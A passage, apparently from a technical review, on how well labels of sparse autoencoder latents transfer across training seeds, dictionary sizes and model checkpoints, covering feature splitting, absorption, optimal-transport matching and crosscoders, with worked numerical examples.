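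Notes that involve several latents are less likely to carry over. Suppose a researcher has explained a behaviour by five labelled latents acting together. If each has a 30% chance of being shared and the chances are independent, all five reappear in about one case in 400. If each chance were 80%, all five would reappear in about one case in three.

The labels that people care about may transfer somewhat better than average. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each latent and scored how well the description predicted where the latent was active. Latents shared across more seeds scored higher. Latents that were active more often were also more likely to be shared, although many orphans were active quite often.

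Still, some orphans had very good descriptions, so a good description does not show that a latent will appear in another dictionary. One orphan responded to country abbreviations in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1. The Hungarian method paired this orphan with a latent in the other dictionary that responded to single characters inside longer words, often in other languages, and the cosine between the two was 0.10. Transferring the label because of that pairing would have been a mistake.

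Even when dictionaries were trained with nine different seeds, about 35% of the latents in one had no counterpart in any of the others. Overlap fell as Paulo and Belrose increased the number of latents or the number active at once, and it rose with longer training. They conclude, much as Zhao does, that a dictionary is a useful decomposition rather than a complete list of the model's features.

Given the 30% figure, a new dictionary for a fine-tuned model could lack counterparts for 70% of the old labels even if the fine-tuning had no effect on any of them.

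### Consistency as a training goal

In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue that separately trained dictionaries often disagree but don't have to. They want researchers to choose designs and settings partly by how well separate runs agree, and to report that agreement alongside reconstruction error. One of their reasons is that if latents reappear reliably, researchers can reuse and refine their interpretations instead of repeating the labelling for each new dictionary, as they have to now.

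They measure consistency as the average absolute decoder cosine after one-to-one assignment. For TopK dictionaries with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M, the average was 0.80. The 42% that Paulo and Belrose report for the same model is a share of latents, not an average similarity. The three latents in the invented example average 0.79, although one of them has no clear partner. An average of 0.80 could also occur if four in five latents matched perfectly and the rest matched nothing.

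The 0.80 is also close to a best case, because Song and colleagues tried a range of settings for each type of dictionary and kept the one with the highest consistency across three runs. That is a fair way to show what is attainable, but a team that picks its settings for other reasons should expect lower consistency.

Song and colleagues also tested whether a high cosine between matched latents means their labels agree. They generated a description for each latent in a matched pair, and a language model rated how similar the two descriptions were on a scale from 1 to 10. Each reported rating is an average over 20 pairs.

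| Decoder cosine | Matched pairs in this band | Similarity of descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07–0.11 | 34 | 1.7 |
| 0.11–0.19 | 311 | 2.2 |
| 0.19–0.34 | 975 | 3.3 |
| 0.34–0.58 | 1,423 | 4.1 |
| 0.58–1.00 | 13,640 | 8.3 |

Labels generally don't transfer between directions with a cosine similarity below about 0.58. Above that they usually seem to, but the top band holds 83% of all pairs and mixes barely similar directions with nearly identical ones, so the table gives no reason to prefer a cut-off of 0.7 to one of 0.6 or 0.85. Justifying a cut-off would require dividing that band more finely and reading examples from each part.

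Rare latents matched less well. Those active on fewer than about 2.4 tokens per million had an average cosine of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the 33 most frequent. This is a problem if the most important labels are for something rare, such as instructions for a particular kind of attack.

Song and colleagues base their theory on a uniqueness result that, like the one in *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency*, assumes perfect reconstruction. It also assumes that no two different combinations of at most $k$ latents produce the same activation. The result explains why agreement is possible but doesn't guarantee it for real dictionaries.

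Some experiments used artificial data with 80 known features and dictionaries of 160 latents. The learned directions matched the true ones with an average cosine of 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77. When there are more latents than features, several latents can be reasonable versions of one feature, and each run keeps a different selection. An old latent that has no counterpart in the new dictionary is therefore not necessarily an artefact.

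Some object that dictionaries are only useful decompositions. Song and colleagues reply that a decomposition is more useful when it is stable. That seems right, but separate runs can agree and still be inaccurate, since they can all share a bias. A stricter penalty can also increase agreement by leaving out more of the model's activations.

### ReLU or TopK

The evidence conflicts on which type of dictionary reproduces better. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU dictionaries with a penalty overlapped more than TopK ones, even at similar numbers of active latents. Song and colleagues found the reverse, and they attribute the low average score of their ReLU dictionaries largely to a large group of latents that were almost never active. The two experiments also used different layers, sizes and amounts of text.

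Gerasimov and colleagues' results support Paulo and Belrose's. On GPT-2, with a little over 60 latents active per token, 81% of ReLU latents reappeared in nearly all the other runs, compared with 52% of TopK latents. But the ReLU dictionary explained 83% of the variance of the activations, compared with 89% for the TopK dictionary. Most of the evidence favours ReLU for keeping labels, although the labels cover somewhat less of the model.

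### How much text, and which text

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) studied how much text it takes to train a dictionary. They trained dictionaries on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and matched each to a reference dictionary trained on 500 million, using Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared latent. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-2B. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that limits the average number of active latents over a batch of tokens.

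| Type | Training tokens | Encoder and decoder choose the same partner | Shared (both cosines also above 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million tokens, and sometimes at 5 million. A team that judged its dictionary by reconstruction alone could stop training long before the latents had settled.

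The gap between the last two columns shows the risk of transferring labels on weak matches. In one pair, the encoder and decoder agreed on the match and the average cosine was between 0.4 and 0.6, but the latent in the smaller run responded to medical words, especially about cancer, and its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with an average cosine above 0.8, both latents responded to comparatives, such as those followed by "than".

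These figures may overstate how well separately trained dictionaries match. In two of the three example pairs, the latent has the same number in both dictionaries (2782 and 1507), which would be extremely unlikely if the order were random. The runs probably started from the same random weights. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar doubt about an earlier success in matching latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, because they learned that the Gemma Scope dictionaries it used had all started from one seed. Reusing the old seed might therefore be an easy way to keep more labels, but neither paper tests this.

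Training on more text makes latents more likely to reappear in a separately trained dictionary, but only up to a point. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on up to 10 billion tokens, about 8% of latents still almost never reappeared.

The choice of training text also matters. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) suspected in *FaithfulSAE* that latents vary more when the text is unlike what the model has learned to handle. They had each model generate the text used to train its dictionaries, then compared these with dictionaries trained on instruction datasets. They matched latents one to one and counted a latent as shared if the cosine similarity between its decoder vector and its match's was at least 0.7.

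For Pythia-2.8B, two runs shared 29% of latents on the model's own text, 22% on each of two instruction collections and 13% on a third, called FLAN. For the smaller Pythia-1.4B, the figure was 61% on FLAN and about 71% on the other three datasets. The model's own text did no better than ordinary web text, and slightly worse for most models. Unusual text seems to reduce matches, but ordinary web text is good enough.

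The same experiments gave 9% to 11% for Llama 3.1 8B, well below the 30% that Paulo and Belrose found for a closely related model. Cho and colleagues trained on 150 million tokens, and their dictionaries described a different part of the network from Paulo and Belrose's. A model has no single reproducibility rate, so a team has to measure the rate for its own dictionaries.

### Massive activations

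In many language models, a few coordinates of a few tokens' activations take extremely large values. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that these values make the most important latents especially hard to match. They ranked the latents of TopK dictionaries by how much setting each one to zero worsened the model's predictions. In five models, including GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B, 43 to 48 of the top 50 had no counterpart in another run, compared with an expected 19 to 27 of a random 50.

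The large values put 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers along one direction. This direction is the same in every run, but a TopK dictionary can rebuild it in many ways. Suppose it is (1, 0, 0) and the activation is (6, 0, 0). One run might learn the directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0). With an activation of 5 on each, the sum is exactly (6, 0, 0). Another run might learn (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8), which give the same sum with the same activations. Every cosine between the two runs' directions is 0.36, so no latent in one run has a match in the other.

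The latents in such a pair rank as so important because removing one leaves the other uncancelled. They make up only about 1% of a dictionary, but a researcher who labels latents in order of importance would start with them.

This also explains part of ReLU's advantage. A single latent with direction (1, 0, 0) needs an activation of 6, while the pairs need 5 + 5 = 10, so a penalty on activity favours the single latent. In GPT-2, 100% of the top 50 reappeared with ReLU and 5.5% with TopK. Adding the penalty to TopK raised its share from about 6% to 95%.

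Delisle and Tan's remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 that reappeared from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Across the whole dictionary the share stayed between 44% and 68%, so the change helps preserve the labels at the top of the ranking but does little for the rest. The two Gemma models they tested did not have this problem, because less of their variance lies along one direction.

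### Evidence from neighbours

In function matching, the surrounding functions can support a weak match, as the callers did for the placeholders in the radio program. None of the seed comparisons above uses this kind of evidence. They score each pair of latents separately, and even one-to-one assignment only adds the constraint that two latents can't share a match. This is like running QBinDiff without the call graph.

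Links between latents in a dictionary, such as which ones tend to be active together, could be used like calls between functions. Suppose A2 is often active on the same tokens as A1, and in the new dictionary B1 is often active alongside B2 but never alongside B3. Since A1 clearly corresponds to B1, this would favour matching A2 to B2, where the cosines alone weren't enough to choose between B2 and B3. An objective like QBinDiff's could reward preserving these links as it does preserving calls.

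Gerasimov and colleagues list related methods, including matchers based on optimal transport, which can divide one latent's match among several, and graphs that trace similar latents from layer to layer. The graphs build on matches between the layers of one model and do not check matches between seeds. Ablation, which means removing a latent's contribution and observing the effect, provides a different kind of support. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting how many matched pairs pass such a test, but leaves open whether a latent that passes keeps its name.

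Links between latents would probably help with matching less than calls between functions do. In Mengin's comparisons of OpenSSL versions, 72% of functions had a counterpart on average, so if these functions were a random subset, both functions in a call would have counterparts about half the time. With 30% of latents shared, the same assumption gives only 9% for links, and most latents would have few matched neighbours to use as evidence.

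## When one labelled feature is split among several

The usual rules for matching two dictionaries pair each old latent with at most one new latent. When the new dictionary is larger, several new latents often together represent what one old latent did, and the old label then fits each of them only loosely.

### Splitting and absorption

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites an example of splitting from earlier research at Anthropic. One latent in a small dictionary was active on base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. In a larger dictionary, three latents covered base64: one for letters in base64 text, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text.

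The old label, "base64", is true of all three new latents but doesn't tell them apart, so someone has to read the new examples and make each copy of the label more specific. Carrying labels from the larger dictionary to the smaller one would give a single latent three labels, each too narrow.

Absorption is harder to notice. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) describes a case first reported by Chanin and others. A latent for words that start with S is not active on the word "short", because a separate latent for "short" is active instead. The general latent's top examples all still start with S, so a reader who checks the label against them will confirm it. But anyone who uses the latent to find every word that starts with S will miss some.

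Training favours a dictionary whose "dog" latent stays silent on labradors, because this reduces both the number of active latents and the penalty on their activity. Suppose the model represents "dog" along the direction (1, 0) and "labrador" along (0, 1), and a mention of a labrador produces the activation (1, 1). With one latent for each direction, both are active at 1, for a total of 2. A single latent with the direction (0.71, 0.71) reproduces this activation at a strength of 1.41, so the dictionary learns a "labrador" latent that includes the dog direction.

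Dorrell derives a general rule from the standard training objective: in an optimal dictionary, no latent is active only when another latent is also active. Separate latents for "labrador" and "dog" would break this rule, since every labrador is a dog. Splitting avoids this by giving each breed its own latent, and absorption by having one latent for labradors and another for all other dogs. Neither shows that the model lacks a general concept of dogs.

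Dorrell checked a simplified form of the rule on a public dictionary for GPT-2 small and found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents on text similar to the training text. Violations appeared on French and German Wikipedia and on code. On French text, for example, a latent for French loan words was active whenever a grammatical latent for words like "as" was. Which latent covers which cases therefore depends on the text as well as on the model.

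The training objective favors splitting at every dictionary size. If a token activates two latents, a new latent pointing in the direction of that token's activation can reconstruct it with less total activity. With an unlimited number of latents, the best solution gives every distinct direction in the data its own latent. Training ever larger dictionaries with this objective therefore won't lead to a final list of labels.

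### Stitching two dictionaries together

After training a larger dictionary, a team needs to know which new latents refine old, labelled ones and which capture something the old dictionary missed. Leask and colleagues developed a test for this called stitching. They used eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two from Gemma Scope, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

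One test is to insert a latent from the larger dictionary into the smaller one, adding its contribution to the reconstruction, and measure the error again. If the error falls, the latent adds information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and it is called a novel latent. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already represented that information, which is now counted twice, and the latent is called a reconstruction latent.

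Trying every combination would take too long, so the larger dictionary's latents were sorted by their highest decoder cosine with any latent in the smaller one. For GPT-2, adding latents below about 0.7 tended to reduce the error, and adding those above it tended to increase it. For Gemma, the cut-off was about 0.4. A team that applied the usual 0.7 cut-off to the Gemma dictionaries would therefore mistake many latents that overlap with labelled ones for new ones.

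Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 (43%) were novel compared with the smallest dictionary. Adding them all to the smallest dictionary reduced its squared error by almost 10%. One was a latent for the phrase "make sure". Its nearest neighbours in the smallest dictionary had cosines of only about 0.3, so no old label corresponds to a latent like this. Where this latent was active, the smallest dictionary's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger dictionary's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52.

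Reconstruction latents have to replace old latents rather than be added alongside them. Leask and colleagues link an old latent to a new one whenever their cosine is above the cut-off, then swap each connected group as a unit. By adding the novel latents and swapping the groups, they moved step by step from a dictionary of 768 latents to one of 12,288. The swaps usually reduced the number of active latents per token, because the larger dictionary represents the same information with fewer of them.

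These groups help in carrying labels over because they show which old and new latents resemble each other. A group with one old latent and three new ones is a split. In other groups, a new latent resembles several old ones because the larger dictionary has combined them. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with objects of three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can use six latents, one for each colour and each shape, with two active on every object. A larger one can use nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square", with only one active on every object.

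The nine-latent dictionary has no latent for "blue" alone, but three of its latents include blue. If colour and shape contribute equally, each of the three has a cosine of 0.71 with the old "blue" direction, just above the usual cut-off. If shape outweighs colour by 0.8 to 0.6, the cosines fall to 0.6 and the label "blue" is lost.

### A dictionary of a dictionary

To see how often latents combine simpler ones, Leask and colleagues trained a second dictionary on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. It learned 2,304 "meta-latents", about four of which were active on each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into several meta-latents, including ones for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany and words that start with a capital E.

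Leask and colleagues tested the breakdowns by giving GPT-4o-mini descriptions of the meta-latents active on one latent and asking it to pick that latent from descriptions of five. It chose correctly 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of ordinary dictionaries of similar size, and replacing the meta-latents' directions with the nearest ones from those dictionaries made reconstruction only slightly worse.

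This is good evidence that many latents in large dictionaries are partly combinations. But the meta-dictionary explained only 55% of the variance of the directions, so the "Einstein" latent may also contain something specific to Einstein, which a label built from the parts would miss.

Leask and colleagues asked whether dictionaries find canonical units, meaning a list of features that is unique, complete and atomic (impossible to break down further). They concluded that no dictionary size provides such a list, because small dictionaries are incomplete and the latents of large ones are often not atomic. They recommended trying several sizes and choosing whichever suits the task. They studied only two models, and none of their dictionaries were as large as those of Templeton and colleagues.

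Dictionary size mattered more than the seed in their experiments. Between two GPT-2 dictionaries of the same size, 94% of latents had a counterpart with a cosine above 0.7. That is far more than Paulo and Belrose found, probably in part because these were ReLU dictionaries and the matching rule was looser, requiring only a similar decoder direction. A team that keeps the old size and design may avoid much of the splitting, but it would never label what the old dictionary missed.

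### Dividing a label in proportion

When a latent splits, it helps to estimate how much of it went to each resulting latent. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, calculate this with optimal transport, which finds the most efficient way to move a quantity from one arrangement to another.

They first scale every direction to length 1. A latent's energy is then its average squared activation, and its weight is its share of the total energy of its dictionary. The similarity of old latent $i$ and new latent $j$ depends on when they are active, and the cost of moving energy between them depends on that similarity:

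$$s_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_i f'_j]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f_i^2]\;\mathbb{E}[f_j'^2]}}, \qquad c_{ij} = 2\,(1 - s_{ij}).$$

This is the correlation without subtracting the averages. A transport plan is a table of nonnegative amounts $P_{ij}$ in which each row sums to the old latent's weight and each column to the new latent's weight. The method chooses the plan that minimizes the total cost plus a small term, which favours spreading the amounts out and makes the answer unique. Dividing $P_{ij}$ by the weight of old latent $i$ gives the fraction of that weight that goes to new latent $j$.

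A split with two tokens shows the arithmetic. The activations in this example are invented.

| Latent | Activation on token 1 | Activation on token 2 | Energy | Similarity to the old latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| old "base64" | 8 | 6 | 50 | 1 |
| new "letters in base64" | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.8 |
| new "digits in base64" | 0 | 6 | 18 | 0.6 |

The first new latent has 64% of the old latent's energy and a similarity of 32 / √(50 × 32) = 0.8. The second has 36% and a similarity of 18 / √(50 × 18) = 0.6. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that in any clean split, a part with a fraction $p$ of the old latent's energy has a similarity of $\sqrt{p}$ to it. With a threshold of 0.7, a researcher would find the first latent, for letters, and miss the second, for digits. The transport plan sends 64% of the old latent to the first and 36% to the second.

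A part needs at least 49% of the old latent's energy to pass a similarity threshold of 0.7, so at most two parts of a clean split can pass. If a latent splits into three equal parts, each has a similarity of 0.58 and the label has no match, although together the new latents cover every token the old one did.

In this model of splitting, all the parts have the same direction as the old latent, so their decoder cosines are all 1. Decoder cosines would find both parts but give no hint of their relative size. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that the two measures can disagree completely, even between latents of dictionaries that reconstruct every activation perfectly:

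- Suppose all activations lie along one direction, with varying strength. One latent handles strengths up to 2 and another handles the rest. Their decoder cosine is 1 and their activation similarity is 0.
- Suppose all activations contain two perpendicular directions in equal amounts, and each latent handles one direction. Their decoder cosine is 0 and their activation similarity is 1.

The extremes may be rare in practice. Leask and colleagues compared their two smallest GPT-2 dictionaries and found that the two measures agreed closely (R² = 0.87) for pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5.

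Absorption also has a simple solution in this framework. Suppose the new "short" latent has absorbed 36% of the energy of the old "starts with S" latent. The plan sends 36% of the old "starts with S" latent to the new "short" latent and the other 64% to the new general one. It sends all of the old "short" latent to the new "short" latent, which is active on exactly the same tokens. However, the new "short" latent's decoder direction has turned toward the S direction. If the S direction is twice as strong as the "short" direction on those tokens, the cosine between the old and new "short" decoder directions is only 0.45, and a cut-off on decoder cosine would lose the "short" label.

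These results treat each group of latents in isolation, but in a full dictionary all the latents compete for the same energy. For a very small model trained on children's stories, Suvorikova and colleagues compared two latents from different seeds that shared the top tokens "mom", "dad" and "my". About 99% of the first latent's energy went to the second, but this made up only 55% of the second latent's energy. The first latent's label would therefore describe only about half of what the second does.

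All of a latent's energy must be assigned to partners, even if the latent has no real counterpart, much as QBinDiff has to pair a deleted function with an unrelated one. Suvorikova and colleagues therefore also calculate the share that goes to partners below a cost limit. The choice of limit matters, because one equivalent to a similarity of 0.7 would again exclude the 36% part.

The method also gives less weight to rare latents, since they have little energy. In dictionaries for GPT-2, Pythia-160M and a small story model, the lowest-energy latents, which together had about 10% of the energy, accounted for 28% to 40% of the mismatch. A good overall score can therefore hide poor matches for many of them. Suvorikova and colleagues also warn that a large fraction doesn't prove that two latents mean the same thing.

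### Latents that come back in every run

Splitting explains lost labels best when the dictionary has grown. Gerasimov and colleagues found a different pattern when only the seed had changed. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries, each with 16,384 latents, on the same GPT-2 activations in the same order. A latent's reappearance rate is the fraction of the other 95 dictionaries that contain a latent with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 to it. For example, a latent with a counterpart in 76 of them has a rate of 0.8.

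The average rate was about 0.75, but few latents were near the average. Roughly half reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and 8% to 10% reappeared in at most 5%, though two of the paper's tables give somewhat different shares for what appears to be the same setting. Most of the remaining latents had rates closer to 1 than to 0. Comparing only two seeds would not reveal this spread, since a latent with a rate of 0.6 and one with a rate of 1 could both match.

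Losing the unstable latents seems to do less harm than their number suggests. Gerasimov and colleagues compared removing random sets of stable latents with removing sets of unstable latents four times as large, because the unstable ones are active less often. Removing the unstable latents barely affected reconstruction or next-token prediction, while removing the stable ones did much more damage. These are average effects, though, and a latent that matters on a few unusual inputs would barely change them.

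The wording of a latent's label is a fair guide to whether the latent is stable. In descriptions written by a language model, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of those for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. One unstable latent responded to words that begin with "Tor", while one stable latent responded to "no longer" and similar constructions. In a test of 100 descriptions from the most and least stable latents, GPT-5 saw only the descriptions and told the two groups apart 88% of the time.

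Gerasimov and colleagues also trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. Some of the resulting descriptions still scored highly at predicting when latents were active, but few of the latents reappeared with another seed.

### Labels that belong to a group of directions

Two runs can learn latents that cover the same region of activation space but divide it differently, just as they can rebuild a massive activation from different latents. In the invented example below, each activation has three numbers and each of the two runs learns three latents.

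| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in run A | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Direction in run B | (⅔, ⅔, ⅓) | (−⅔, ⅓, ⅔) | (⅓, −⅔, ⅔) |
| Activations for (1, 1, 5) in run A | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Activations for (1, 1, 5) in run B | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Both runs reproduce the activation (1, 1, 5) exactly with three active latents, but no latent in run A has a cosine above 0.67 with any latent in run B, so every label in run A is lost. Every direction in run A is still a combination of the directions in run B. A label such as "word fragments" could apply to each group as a whole, but no latent in run B can take over the label of run A's third latent. Both runs use the same number of active latents, so a limit on that number gives no reason to choose either one. A penalty on activity would be lower for run A, whose activations add up to 7 instead of 9.

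Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The directions of unstable latents filled fewer dimensions than those of stable latents. The main dimensions that the unstable latents occupied in one run also accounted well for the unstable latents of other runs, even though the individual directions didn't match.

They then built artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The 80 ordinary features were recovered almost every time, but the 20 in the plane only about a quarter of the time. This shows that crowding features into a few dimensions is enough to produce unstable latents, though, as Gerasimov and colleagues point out, it doesn't prove that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

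The region they found in GPT-2 is also very large. By their measure, its effective dimension is about 450 to 500 out of 768, and a region that size would contain roughly 60% of a random direction's squared length. Knowing only that a label belongs somewhere in it therefore gives a researcher almost no information. A useful group label would need a small set of latents, perhaps half a dozen, that another run reproduces as a set. Gerasimov and colleagues did not look for such sets.

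They built a dictionary with few unstable latents by pooling the latents of several runs, removing near-duplicates, keeping the 16,384 with the highest reappearance rates, and training the result briefly on about 2 million tokens. Even when they pooled only four runs, most of the latents they kept reappeared reliably. The new dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one, and the descriptions of its latents scored slightly better. It did a little worse on two tests that remove latents to change a particular behaviour.

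If a team plans to keep its labels, the extra training runs may well cost less than labelling thousands of latents that the next run won't reproduce. The brief training at the end made some of the chosen latents less reproducible, so it would be better to measure their reproducibility again before labelling them.

### What the dictionary is an estimate of

Whether a lost label is a failure depends on what a dictionary is. If it is only a useful way to break activations down, as Paulo and Belrose and Zhao suggest, a label describes part of the tool, so some transfers are more helpful than others but none is strictly correct. If it is an imperfect estimate of features the model actually has, a lost label is an error that better training could fix. Gerasimov and colleagues' results are consistent with an intermediate view, in which a dictionary identifies the right regions but its directions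 within some of them are arbitrary.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, make the strongest case for true features. Like the uniqueness result that Song and colleagues use, their theory assumes perfect reconstruction and only one way to build each activation from at most $K$ directions. They prove that if the data also include richly varied examples of every combination of $K$ features, the set of directions is unique. Any smaller dictionary that still reconstructs perfectly must use at least $2K$ latents for some activations.

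A second result is that dictionaries that are too small and only approximate still recover the most common features if their error is close to the best possible for their size, and larger dictionaries recover more. The result requires that no feature always occurs with another, and that the dictionary allows the right number of active latents. A separate version covers hierarchies such as "dog" and "labrador", where a large enough dictionary should find both.

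Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 latents had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each of five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072 latents. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions.

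Peng and colleagues also saw a general latent weaken and then recover as the dictionary grew. In a dictionary of 512 latents, one latent for text beginning with "a" was active on 96% of the examples beginning with "ab". In a dictionary of 2,048, the corresponding latent was active on only 24%, because narrower latents were active instead. In much larger dictionaries, a latent for "a" worked well again. The dip vanished when they allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest.

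The apparent conflict with Dorrell's argument that splitting goes on forever comes from a difference in objectives. Dorrell studies a penalty that always rewards replacing two active latents with one. Peng and colleagues limit the number of active latents and use no penalty, so when the limit leaves room for both "dog" and "labrador", merging them gains nothing. A team that enlarges its dictionary should consider raising this limit too, because a low limit may cause much of the splitting.

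Other theories give conditions at least as demanding. Dorrell cites a proof by Cui and others that requires features to be extremely sparse and their directions to be at least 90 degrees apart. In Dorrell's own analysis, a dictionary recovers features stably when switching one off does not change the range of values the others can take. Hierarchical features violate this condition, and much of what people label is hierarchical.

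The evidence for true features is strongest for common latents that reappear across seeds and sizes. Many rare latents look more like arbitrary directions. The evidence is weakest for combinations such as "blue square", which a dictionary may learn because they let it use one active latent in place of two. Peng and colleagues' results also come from embeddings, so latents may not persist as well in the middle layers of a chat model.

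Reverse engineers meet similar cases. Inlining `check_read` into `read_frame` resembles absorption, and the Libsodium developers' division of one function into two resembles splitting. The source code shows what happened in both cases, and where the vendor has kept debugging information, an analyst can use it to move comments one at a time to the right part.

A researcher can build a similar record for latents by running the same text through both dictionaries and noting which new latents are active on each token where the old latent was active. Doing so requires nothing from the model's developer. The researcher can't tell from this record whether the model treated base64 as one thing before the dictionary divided it, and has no source code to consult.

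## Training one dictionary on several checkpoints

Matching separately trained dictionaries loses many labels even when the model hasn't changed. A researcher can skip the matching by training a crosscoder on all the models or checkpoints at once. Latent 17, for example, is then the same unit for every checkpoint and keeps its label.

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced crosscoders in 2024 to compare different models or the layers of one model. Researchers have since used them to compare models before and after fine-tuning and to follow one model through pretraining.

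### One activation, several decoders

The researcher runs the same text through every checkpoint and collects one activation $\mathbf{x}^{(c)}$ per token from each checkpoint $c$. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, compute the latent activations and the reconstructions as

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{c}\mathbf{w}_i^{(c)}\cdot\mathbf{x}^{(c)} + b_i\Big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}^{(c)} = \mathbf{b}^{\mathrm{dec},(c)} + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i^{(c)}.$$

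Each checkpoint has its own encoder rows and its own directions, but all checkpoints share one activation per latent on each token. If the latent for legal citations has an activation of 3, each checkpoint's reconstruction includes three times that checkpoint's direction for the latent.

Training minimizes the ordinary dictionary objective, summed over the checkpoints:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_c \|\mathbf{x}^{(c)}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}^{(c)}\|_2^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i\sum_c\|\mathbf{d}_i^{(c)}\|_2\Big].$$

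The order of the latents is arbitrary, as in any dictionary, but reordering them moves the directions of all the checkpoints together, so a given index refers to the same latent in every checkpoint. The checkpoints must read the same tokens. Bayazit and colleagues compared only checkpoints from the same training run, so that differences in tokenizer or training data could not explain their findings.

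### New, lost and shared latents

If a latent is of no use in reconstructing one model's activations, the penalty shrinks that model's direction for it towards zero. The relative lengths of the directions therefore indicate where the latent belongs. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, take this measure from Lindsey and colleagues:

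$$\Delta_i = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{\|\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{new}}\|-\|\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{old}}\|}{\max\big(\|\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{new}}\|,\,\|\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{old}}\|\big)}\right).$$

They call a latent shared if $\Delta_i$ is between 0.4 and 0.6, specific to the old model if it is below 0.1, and specific to the new one if it is above 0.9. So a latent is shared when the shorter direction is at least 80% as long as the longer one, and specific when it is at most 20% as long. An invented example:

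| Label | Length in old model | Length in new model | $\Delta_i$ | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| legal citations | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.52 | shared |
| forum signatures | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.03 | lost |
| refusals | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.98 | new |
| apologies | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | none of these |

"Apologies" is present in both models but is twice as strong in the new one. A general change in scale can produce the same pattern. When Minder and colleagues compared a base model with a chat model, the chat model's activations were larger overall, so even the shared latents had values somewhat above 0.5. *Learning to Read Out* avoids this by scaling every checkpoint's data to the same average size before training.

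### What happens to the label

A latent's label needs no transfer, but it can still become wrong. In the basic crosscoder, a latent has only one activation per token, so its top examples are the same for every checkpoint, and rereading them for the new one reveals nothing. The changes to look for are in the latent's decoder directions, which can be compared by cosine, and in what the latent does.

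Bayazit and colleagues estimate a latent's effect on a task as how much the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one would fall if the latent were inactive. They make this estimate at each checkpoint, take its absolute value, and divide by the sum of the absolute values over the checkpoints to get each checkpoint's share. The table shows some of these shares for Pythia-1B on subject–verb agreement, after 1, 4 and 286 billion training tokens.

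| Latent | What it responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4897 | the word ending "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| 3852 | the token "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| 10523 | plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| 14623 | prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

"Prepositions" describes the examples of latent 14623 at every checkpoint, but a note that the latent helps the model choose the right verb form would be true of the last checkpoint and false of the first two. Because the shares use absolute values, they also don't distinguish help from harm. A latent that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another gets 0.5 for each.

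Because the checkpoints share a single activation for each latent, one latent can't represent a feature that appears on some tokens in one checkpoint and on different tokens in another. Training would probably produce two latents, one mainly for each checkpoint, so the old label would seem not to carry over to the new checkpoint.

### Shared latents that look new

Minder and colleagues found two ways the sparsity penalty can make a shared latent look specific to one model.

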